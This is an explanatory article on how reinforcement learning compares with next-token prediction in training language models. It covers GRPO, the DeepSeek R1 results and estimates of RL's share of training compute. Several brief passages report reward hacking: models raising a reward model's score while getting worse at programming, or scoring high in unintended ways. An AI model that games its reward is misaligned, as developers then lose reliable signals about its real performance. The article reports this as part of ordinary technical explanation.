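# Reinforcement learning's growing share of training compute and the role of next-token prediction

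## What do next-token prediction and reinforcement learning each train a model to do?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. In pretraining, the network learns to predict trillions of words of existing text. In post-training, it then learns to answer questions, follow instructions and carry out tasks. For years pretraining used almost all of the computing power, and post-training was short. This began to change in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained at large scale with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL the model attempts problems, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025. Developers have since moved a growing share of their training compute to RL. Researchers disagree about how much RL adds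 to what the model already learned in pretraining, and much of that disagreement stems from what each method optimizes.

### Next-token prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training compares that forecast with the token the writer actually put there. Take the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", count each word as one token, and suppose that a half-trained model gives these (invented) probabilities:

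| Preceding text | Actual next token | Probability p | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | capital | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The capital | of | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| The capital of | France | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The capital of France | is | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| The capital of France is | Paris | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The last column adds up to 8.44, an average of 1.69 per token. That average is the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that pretraining lowers:

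L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | preceding tokens)

Here θ is the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), xₜ is the token at position t, T is the number of predictions, and the logarithm is natural. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. After each batch of text, the training program computes how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it.

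Most of the loss in the example comes from "capital" and "France", which nobody could guess reliably from so little text. A network can only predict "Paris" well if it has stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France. If the model had given "Paris" a probability of 0.10, the loss would have been 2.13. To keep lowering its loss over a large enough body of text, the network has to learn grammar, facts and some patterns of argument, to the extent that they help it predict what comes next.

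Pretraining produces a network called the base model. DeepSeek pretrained V3, the starting point for the experiments described below, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model has 671 billion parameters, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek also added a second loss of the same form for predicting tokens further ahead. A base model continues documents. Given an exam question, it may write the answer or another exam question, since real documents contain both.

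### Reinforcement learning

RL needs a set of prompts and a way to score the model's attempts, but no text to copy. The model receives a prompt, such as a maths problem, and produces a rollout, which is one complete attempt including all its reasoning and any tool use. A grader gives the rollout a numerical score, called the reward. The training program then updates the parameters to make rollouts with high rewards more probable. Rollouts can be long. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Nathan Lambert, 2026) reproduces a chart from Microsoft AI in which the median maths or science rollout took seven minutes and the median software-engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

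The objective is the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[R(q, o)]

In this formula q is a prompt from the training set, o is an answer that the model itself samples, and R is the reward. J is the average score the model would earn if it attempted all the prompts very many times. Unlike a loss, it should go up. The difficulty is that a grader which only returns "right" or "wrong" has no slope to follow. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, set out the standard way round this, the policy gradient:

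∇J(θ) = E[R(q, o) · ∇ log p(o | q)]

The symbol ∇ means the direction in parameter space that increases a quantity fastest. So the program samples answers, computes the parameter change that would make each one more probable, and weights that change by the reward. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which are also used to calculate the cross-entropy loss. This overlap is relevant to whether the training objective has "stayed fixed".

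Used raw, the estimate is very noisy. If all the rewards happened to be positive, for example, the update would push up good and bad answers alike. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, roughly the reward one would expect on that prompt, and to weight each answer by the difference, which researchers call the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual method for language models, estimates the baseline with a second network, typically about as large as the first. DeepSeek's researchers dropped the second network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and took the baseline from the model's other answers to the same question. They named the method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It runs as follows, in the form that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give for DeepSeek's R1 models:

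1. The current model writes a group of G separate answers to one question. (G was 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for R1.)
2. The grader gives each answer a reward rᵢ.
3. The program computes each answer's advantage from the group's own mean and standard deviation: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std.
4. It adjusts the parameters to increase the group average of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aᵢ) − β·KL.
5. The updated model writes new answers to new questions, and the cycle starts again.

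In step 4, ρᵢ is the probability of the answer under the updated network divided by its probability under the network that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio much further once it leaves a set range around 1, which keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. The KL term penalizes distance from a reference copy of the model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (how much one probability distribution differs from another), and β sets the strength of the penalty. DeepSeek kept both restraints loose for R1. In the first RL stage, ε was 10, so clipping affected a rewarded answer only once it had become more than eleven times as probable. β was 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and the latest model became the new reference every 400 steps.

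Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8) = √0.1875, or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes the two correct answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable. Before rounding, the eight advantages sum to zero.

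The advantages change with the difficulty of the problem. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies division by the standard deviation as one of GRPO's biases, because a group whose rewards vary little gets larger advantages for the same difference in reward.

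GRPO's main advantage over PPO seems to be that it needs less tuning and no extra network. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer preprint on the same models, DeepSeek's researchers compare the two on a set of competition maths problems. PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting, but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. They add that long reasoning makes the extra network's job harder, since a model that revises its work halfway through gives few early clues about whether it will end up right.

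### Where the two differ

The text used in pretraining is fixed before training begins. In RL, the model generates its training data, and the data change as the model changes. RL therefore depends on the model's initial ability. If every attempt in a group sampled for a problem fails, all the rewards are zero and the group produces no update, so a simple right-or-wrong reward works only on a model that already succeeds occasionally.

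RL also provides much less feedback per token. The six-token sentence about Paris supplied five targets, whereas an RL answer of five thousand tokens supplies a single score. GRPO in its basic form applies that score to every token, so it reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution as much as the step that solved the problem, and discourages a sound step in a failed solution as much as the mistake. Only averaging over many attempts separates the useful steps from the others. *DeepSeekMath* also tested scoring each reasoning step separately. *DeepSeek-R1* reports abandoning this approach because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and a model in training learns to exploit a learned reward model.

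The two methods also score a model differently. Next-token prediction uses cross-entropy, which measures how closely the model's predictions match what somebody wrote. The model is trained to predict false statements in the text as well as true ones, and it gets no credit for a correct statement that the author didn't make. In DeepSeek's RL runs on maths, the reward depended on the final answer and a minor formatting requirement, "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself", as Guo and colleagues put it. A model trained this way can reach the answer by a method that no author in its training text used, or get a high score in a way the developers did not intend.

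### The usual pipeline

Developers generally combine the two methods in the same order. Pretraining comes first and produces the base model. Many developers then continue pretraining on selected data with the same loss, a stage also called midtraining. In one experiment in *DeepSeekMath*, training a small model on 150 billion more tokens of mathematical text raised its score on grade-school word problems from 2.9% to 20.5%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next and also uses next-token prediction, on example answers that the model should imitate. RL comes last. The larger model in *DeepSeekMath* scored 46.8% on competition maths after SFT and 51.7% after RL on about 144,000 questions, which was useful but modest compared with the gains that came a year later.

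RL comes in two main kinds, which differ in where the reward comes from. The older kind learns from human preferences. In OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), Lambert's example of the classic recipe, people compared pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learned to predict their choices, and PPO trained the language model to score well with it. But a reward model only approximates what people want. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a run in which the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while the language model got worse at programming contests, a problem usually called reward hacking.

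The other kind uses verifiable rewards, which come from checking the model's output. For maths, the grader compares the final answer with a reference answer, and for code, it runs the program against test cases. DeepSeek's collection for R1 held 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because the team had no dependable way to mark them. Such a check is much harder to exploit than a reward model, but it covers only tasks whose results can be checked this way. The two kinds have since become less distinct. Lambert notes that developers now rely heavily on language models as graders where no mechanical check exists.

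### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

As late as 2023, post-training was mostly used to improve how models behaved. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which Lambert quotes, credited it with better "factuality and adherence to desired behavior". On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. The company had used RL to train the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question paper for strong high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, while the earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%. OpenAI also plotted o1's accuracy against RL compute on a logarithmic scale, and accuracy was still rising at the end of the plot. The comparison with GPT-4o does not isolate the effect of RL, since o1 also wrote far more before answering and OpenAI did not describe what the two models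 had in common. The Georgetown research centre CSET noted that OpenAI had published little about how the training worked.

Four months later, DeepSeek released both its recipe and its model files. One of its models, R1-Zero, comes close to isolating the effect of RL because it is DeepSeek-V3's base model trained directly with RL, without SFT first. DeepSeek used a template to instruct the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, and gave equal weight in the reward to getting the correct result and following the format. The run lasted 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, about 5.3 million answers in total, and used little compute compared with pretraining.

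Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run, or to 86.7% when the model answered each problem several times and the most common answer counted. (The first version of the preprint gave 71.0% for a single attempt.) The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though the reward included no term for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after about step 8,000. Part of the late improvement came from doubling the maximum answer length at step 8,200, when both accuracy and length jumped.

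Some of the AIME gain may reflect memorization, since V3's training text runs to July 2024, after that year's exam. DeepSeek removed passages that shared long word sequences with test questions, but acknowledges that this cannot catch paraphrases. Memorization is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the base model was trained on the same text and scored 15.6%, and R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad paper from after the cutoff. The low starting point does make RL's effect look somewhat larger. The ordinary chat version of V3, built on the same base, scored 39.2% on AIME, though its post-training had already included material from an R1-series model.

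R1-Zero was not a usable product. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was poor at general requests. For R1 the team went back to the base model and alternated SFT with RL. The scores that Guo and colleagues give for each stage show what the alternation did:

| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | Instruction following (IF-Eval) | Win rate in general chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
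| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT of the base model on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | RL on reasoning tasks | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT of the base model on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The first RL stage added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, which made it more readable but slightly reduced accuracy. The last stage added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only for the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer led to reward hacking.

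The SFT rows are, to my eye-catching surprise at least on first reading, the more instructive ones.

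## How much training compute goes to reinforcement learning?

DeepSeek's R1 models made their large gains in mathematics with little RL compared with pretraining. That ratio was normal in early 2025. Developers that have published figures for more than one model have since increased the amount of RL, but recent figures range from about a tenth of pretraining compute to several times as much. Part of this range reflects real differences in how much RL developers use, and the rest comes from differences in what they count. Some figures are in chip-hours and others in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), several have no stated unit, and many cover all of post-training, not just RL.

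### The published figures

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives an unusually complete breakdown of the model's training compute. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), preparing the model for longer documents took another 119,000, and all of post-training took 5,000. Post-training therefore made up 0.18% of the total, or about $10,000 out of $5.58 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. These figures understate RL's contribution, because V3's post-training used material from an R1-series model and the total excludes the compute used to train that model. Still, such a small share for post-training was ordinary at the time. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimates that until about September 2024 most language models received 100 times more compute in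 pretraining than in post-training.

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL. He said that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains", and that companies were hurrying to raise it to "hundreds of millions and billions". Epoch AI, which quotes him in a 2025 analysis of reasoning models, notes that the $0.1 million and $1 million figures may be hypothetical rather than estimates for any real model.

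R1 is a rare case in which an outside estimate can be compared with the developer's own figures. Epoch AI estimated that the RL behind R1 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of V3's pretraining compute, and cost about $1 million, assuming the model generated two trillion tokens during RL. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported using 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for preparing SFT data, at a total cost of $294,000. Together these amount to 5.5% of the chip-hours used to pretrain V3.

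The proportion must be even lower in FLOP. An H800 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 147,000 chip-hours would fall short of 6 × 10²³ FLOP even at full speed. At a more realistic 10% of full speed, the chips would deliver about 5 × 10²² FLOP, less than 2% of V3's pretraining. The error is probably in the token count. Two trillion tokens spread over the 5.3 million answers of the R1-Zero run would make about 380,000 tokens per answer, but the actual answers were only thousands of tokens long.

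Two other models from spring 2025 used even less RL compute relative to pretraining. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100 hours for the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Epoch AI converts this to roughly 10²³ FLOP, under 1% of the pretraining compute of the Llama model that Nvidia started from. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning went through 90 RL steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem. If an attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, the total was about 460 million tokens, which would take less than 0.01% of the pretraining compute. Both models did well on reasoning tests, but they had first been trained on solutions written by other companies' reasoning models, R1 in Nvidia's case and OpenAI's o3-mini in Microsoft's. These percentages exclude the RL compute used to train R1 and o3-mini.

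For o3, OpenAI gave only a relative amount. A chart from the launch shows o3 with ten times the training compute of o1, which had come out four months earlier. OpenAI did not explain the axis, but Epoch AI argues that it almost certainly shows RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25% on AIME. If the axis included pretraining, that version would have had almost none, which would make such a score very unlikely.

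xAI went much further with Grok 4 in July 2025. The company said that it had used ten times as much compute on RL as for Grok 3, The Information reported, and a chart at the launch drew the RL bar level with the bar for pretraining. The presentation also indicated that the two models had the same amount of pretraining. If so, RL went from about a tenth of the pretraining compute to an equal amount in one generation.

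*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists too little post-training compute among the reasons open models trail closed ones, and puts DeepSeek's own post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. It does not give a unit for that comparison or say whether the pretraining cost includes the 944 billion tokens of continued pretraining that V3.2 received. If the comparison is with V3's original pretraining run, measured in GPU-hours, then post-training took at least 266,000 GPU-hours, more than fifty times what V3's post-training took a year earlier.

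The highest figures come from Cursor, which makes a programming tool and trains its Composer models on top of other developers' base models. For Composer 1.5, in February 2026, Cursor scaled up RL twentyfold on the same base model as the previous version. Post-training compute exceeded the compute used to pretrain that base, according to the digital agency Digital Applied, a second-hand source. In March, a Cursor vice-president said that the base model for Composer 2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

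Cursor says that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went to "additional training and RL", up ten percentage points from Composer 2. Because both models share the same base, this means Cursor's own contribution nearly doubled, from three times the base model's compute to 5.7 times.

| Date | Model | Amount | Unit | Who said it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | All post-training: 5,000 of 2.788 million (0.18%) | H800-hours | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
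| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | RL: 6 × 10²³, about 20% of the base's pretraining | FLOP | Epoch AI (estimate, probably far too high) |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Zero, R1 and SFT data: 147,000, about 5.5% of the base's pretraining | H800-hours | DeepSeek, in September 2025 |
| Spring 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | RL: under 1% of the base's pretraining | FLOP | Epoch AI, from Nvidia's chip-hours |
| Spring 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | RL: under 0.01% of pretraining | FLOP | Epoch AI (estimate) |
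| Spring 2025 | o3 | RL: ten times o1's | Not stated | OpenAI, as Epoch AI reads its chart |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | RL: level with pretraining, ten times Grok 3's | Not stated | xAI |
| Late 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | All post-training: above 10% of pretraining | "Cost" | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| Feb 2026 | Composer 1.5 | All post-training: above the base's pretraining | "Compute" | Cursor, according to Digital Applied |
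| Mar 2026 | Composer 2 | All training after the base: about 75% of the total | "Compute" | Cursor, according to eWeek |
| 2026 | Composer 2.5 | All training after the base: 85% of the total | "Compute" | Cursor |

Comparable numbers for the newest models are mostly missing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes each stage of the company's post-training pipeline but gives no compute shares. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) highlights RL on coding, agent and general tasks but does not give the amount of RL. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published RL's share of training compute for their current flagship models.

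### Chip-hours and FLOP

Each token takes somewhat more FLOP in RL than in pretraining. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the common approximations that running a model with N parameters takes 2N FLOP per token, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and that training it takes 6N per token. Pretraining involves only the training pass, but in RL the model must first generate the token, which brings the total to 8N. For a model such as DeepSeek-V3, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts the active ones. Epoch AI's figure for R1 fits this rule, which gives 8 × 37 billion active parameters × 2 trillion tokens = 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule leaves out some computation, such as running a reward model.

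The difference in time is much larger. In pretraining the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. A model writing an answer produces its tokens one after another, and for each one the chip has to fetch parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Some rollouts also take far longer than others, and chips may sit idle until the last ones finish. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor reduces the waiting by generating rollouts and updating the model at the same time on separate machines.

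Utilization is the FLOP a chip performs divided by the most it could perform in the same time. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilization of 15–35% for pretraining and SFT and 5–20% for RL. The article's appendix instead gives 1–10% for RL, so the RL figure is quite uncertain.

For Grok 4 the unit makes a considerable difference. Suppose that xAI pretrained the model on 100,000 H100 chips for three months, about 7.8 million seconds, and then used the same chips for three months of RL. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. With 40% utilization in pretraining and 12% in RL, the amounts are:

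Pretraining: 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

RL: 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.12 × 7.8 million ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

RL then has a 50% share by chip-time and about 23% by FLOP. The inputs are guesses, and the total may well be too high. They imply about 430 million H100-hours, whereas Epoch AI estimates 246 million for Grok 4, at a cost of $490 million. But the total cancels out of the share. When both stages take equal time on the same chips, the RL share by FLOP is

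u(RL) / (u(RL) + u(pretraining))

where u is utilization. Taking the geometric middle of each range in Denain and Wu's main text gives about 30%. Their appendix's range for RL brings it down to about 12%.

All this assumes that the bars in xAI's chart stand for chip-time. If they stand for FLOP, RL had half the FLOP and about 77% of the chip-time, assuming the same 40% and 12% utilization. Chip-hours measure what a developer gave up to do the RL, and so do dollars if it rents its chips by the hour. FLOP are more useful for comparing a run with older models, since researchers usually report the size of a training run in FLOP.

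### What the figures include

Cursor's 85% is an upper limit on RL's share of Composer 2.5's training compute, because it also covers continued pretraining on top of Kimi K2.5, and *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives no split between the two. For Composer 2, Cursor continued pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code, in sequences of 32,000 and later 256,000 tokens, followed by a short round of SFT. All of that is next-token prediction, though it also prepares the model for RL. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* found, in a test on a smaller model, that a lower loss before RL predicted a higher reward after it. RL makes up more than half of Composer 2.5's total compute only if the other stages took less than 35 of the 85 percentage points, or about 41% of the compute that Cursor added.

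Composer 1.5 is better evidence that RL can outgrow pretraining, despite the lower figure. Cursor did its first continued pretraining for Composer 2, according to eWeek, so the post-training of Composer 1.5 must have been mostly RL. The comparison still relies on a second-hand account of Cursor's announcement, and on Cursor knowing how much compute another developer had used on the base model.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, makes RL's share of training compute harder to measure. In *DeepSeek-V4*, RL trains a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics or coding. The final model then generates its own answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of more than ten of these specialists, which act as teachers. This method entirely replaces the last RL stage used in V3.2. The final model still has to generate rollouts, so the new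 stage shares much of RL's low utilization, but it uses the teachers' probabilities instead of a reward. A narrow count of RL compute would therefore exclude this stage, and counting only the final model's training would also exclude the RL used to train the teachers, which may be the larger omission.

Moonshot similarly trained nine teacher models for Kimi K3, covering three fields at three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into one model, according to the commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Across training and evaluation, Moonshot also created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines where a model can run code and use tools. Such machines add to the cost of RL without necessarily adding to a count of GPU-hours or FLOP.

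Every share in the table also leaves out most of what companies spend on research. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final training runs, the ones that produced released models, with total spending on compute for research and development:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Part spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 to Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
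| Z.ai | Jul 2024 to Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The estimates are rough (a single video model makes up about 40% of MiniMax's training cost), but the final runs account for less than half of the total in all three cases. If RL had used half of the compute in OpenAI's final runs in 2024, that would have been about 5% of the company's R&D compute. Nobody outside these companies seems to know RL's share of the other 90%. It could be small, or it could be very large, since developers need many trial runs to find out which problems and rewards work.

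### The effect of the denominator

RL's share of training compute can rise without any extra RL if pretraining shrinks. Epoch AI gives an example in round numbers for a model like GPT-4.5. Under the old approach, OpenAI might have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the methods behind reasoning models, $2 million of post-training could give the same overall performance with only $20 million of pretraining. Post-training would rise from 1% to 9% of the total cost, although spending on it had not changed. Epoch AI describes the tenfold saving as a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks.

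GPT-5 is probably a similar case. Epoch AI estimates that it very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT generation to use less than its immediate predecessor. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI chose to scale post-training on a smaller model because it had neither the time nor the experimental compute to do so on a model of GPT-4.5's size. Post-training's share of compute must have risen both because OpenAI did more of it and because the smaller model needed less pretraining.

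Differences in pretraining compute also explain most of the gap in RL share between R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours and Nvidia used 140,000, on chips with the same peak speed. But Nvidia built on a Llama model pretrained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 13 times as much as V3, so the same amount of RL is a share about 13 times smaller.

More efficient pretraining has a similar effect. Moonshot reports in *Kimi K3* that changes to the model's design and training gave about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, meaning roughly that the same performance takes 40% of the compute. A developer could use such a gain to reduce pretraining compute. In the Grok 4 example, it would fall from 3 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the RL share would rise from 23% to 43% with the same amount of RL. This slightly overstates the effect, because some of the design changes would also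 reduce the compute needed for RL. Moonshot instead used the gain to train a bigger model, with 104 billion active parameters compared with 32 billion in K2.5.

Cursor's 85% share could soon fall, because it depends on starting from a base that Moonshot had already trained. Cursor has announced that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute and the Colossus 2 data centre. If the compute behind Kimi K2.5 is one unit, Composer 2.5 took about 6.7 units, of which Cursor added 5.7, and the new model would take about 67. If Cursor doubled its own later training to 11.3 units and spent the rest on pretraining, its share would drop to 17%. To keep the share at 85%, Cursor would have to increase that later training tenfold.

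### Epoch AI's forecast for 2026

In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that the very fast growth in RL compute would soon have to slow. OpenAI had increased its RL compute tenfold in four months, while total training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year. If RL compute started near R1's level and kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs, above 10²⁶ FLOP, by 2026. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, and progress in reasoning models might slow too.

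The overestimate for R1 weakens this argument only slightly. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, and frontier training compute starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and grows fourfold a year, RL would catch up in about 11 months from a starting point of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or in between 16 and 17 months from 5 × 10²². The growth rate matters more than the starting point, and the estimate of that rate rested on a single comparison between o1 and o3.

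Grok 4 fits the forecast well and came early. By July 2025, its RL had used as much chip-time as pretraining, and the 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example above is close to the 10²⁶ mark. On this reading, RL spending also reached Amodei's "hundreds of millions" within about six months, since half of Epoch AI's $490 million estimate for Grok 4 is $245 million. However, RL still used far fewer FLOP than pretraining, and xAI is only one company.

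The other figures are less helpful for testing the forecast. RL exceeded half of Cursor's training compute in early 2026, but the base model was mid-sized, so this does not put its RL at the scale of the largest runs. DeepSeek's RL compute in late 2025 was 10% of V3's pretraining, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is several hundred times below 10²⁶. The forecast was mainly about models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but no public figures exist for those models. Judging by the growth rate, it probably held for some of them, since a few more tenfold increases in RL compute after o3 would have been enough.

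It is also unclear whether RL's growth has slowed as predicted. In September 2025, Epoch AI again predicted that post-training's fast growth would not last much more than another year, and it expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs overall. Some developers are expanding pretraining again, including Cursor and SpaceXAI with their new model. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues in its K3 report that open developers had moved fast on RL and longer reasoning but barely increased the scale of pretraining, and that they need to push both. If pretraining budgets grow quickly, RL compute can keep rising for years while its share of training compute stays level or falls.

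## How much does a model learn from each unit of reinforcement-learning compute?

RL compute cannot grow faster than total training budgets for long, so its value increasingly depends on how much a model learns from each extra unit. Researchers have estimated this from theory, by counting the information in a reward, and from the few training curves that developers have published. Both methods suggest that a model learns little per unit of RL compute, though the theoretical estimate is weaker evidence than it first seems.

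### The information in a reward

One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If a model has probability p of solving a problem, a pass-or-fail reward for one rollout carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at a success rate of 50%. At 1% the reward carries only 0.08 bits, because failure was almost certain anyway. Even a full bit is very little for a rollout of 10,000 tokens. It comes to 0.0001 bits per token, whereas pretraining has a target at every token.

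A blog post from the Dwarkesh Podcast removes the effect of length by considering an answer of a single token. Next-token prediction reveals the correct token, which is worth −log₂ p bits. RL reveals only whether the model's guess was right. The formulas give these values:

| Chance of a correct answer | Bits from next-token prediction | Bits from a pass-or-fail reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
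| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.08 |

An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens starts in the top row. Using RL alone, it would need about 100,000 guesses to discover that "The sky is" continues with "blue". Above a 50% pass rate, the reward is more informative than next-token prediction, but a model takes a long time to reach that rate. If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same compute, as the post infers from scaling laws, RL from scratch would use nearly all its compute in the rows where the reward provides almost no information.

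Pretraining mostly solves the problem of having too few successes to learn from, but the problem returns on hard tasks. R1's training used 16 attempts per question. If a model has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, all 16 fail about 85% of the time, and the group then produces no update.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model gains from pretraining and from RL in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most text is fairly predictable, and he estimates that each token gives a model about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. For RL on long reasoning, he assumes rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses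 a million output tokens, which brings the figure below a millionth of a bit. Overall, he thinks the move to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

DeepSeek's figures allow a rough check of Ord's range. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in 101,000 chip-hours. Each correctness reward carries at most one bit, so the rewards provided at most 52 bits per chip-hour. V3's pretraining processed 5.6 million tokens per chip-hour. At 1 to 3 bits per token, pretraining provided between 100,000 and 300,000 times as much information per chip-hour, which is well within Ord's range.

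### Why so few bits can be enough

All of R1-Zero's correctness rewards would fit in a file of about 660 kilobytes, yet its AIME score rose fivefold over the run, so counting bits is a poor way to predict how much a model will improve. Ord himself cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that the method with the higher limit doesn't necessarily teach more. He also points out that much of the text on the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of little use to anyone. Some of it can't be learned at all. Training can't teach a model how to complete "Bob's favorite color is", an example from the Dwarkesh Podcast post, but each such sentence still produces an update.

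In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how much the irrelevant detail in example solutions affects training. They froze a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained only a small add-on, with as few as 13 parameters (26 bytes). The model initially scored 76% on grade-school word problems. Training 13 parameters raised the score to 91% with RL and 83% with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and training 120 raised it to 95% and 84%. They attribute the gap to SFT pushing the model to reproduce every token of an example solution, when nothing in the example marks which tokens matter. In RL, they argue, the features that lead to correct answers correlate with the reward, and the rest averages out over many samples.

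The 15-point gain probably overstates how much the model learned from training 13 parameters. In the same paper's experiments on harder mathematics, the untrained model scores 88.2% on the same word problems, so the 76% baseline may partly reflect how the first test presented questions or read the answers. But the result does hold up on harder tests. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from updating the whole network with RL, which raised it to 55.2%. Morris and colleagues also found that Llama models needed more parameters than Qwen models, and suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

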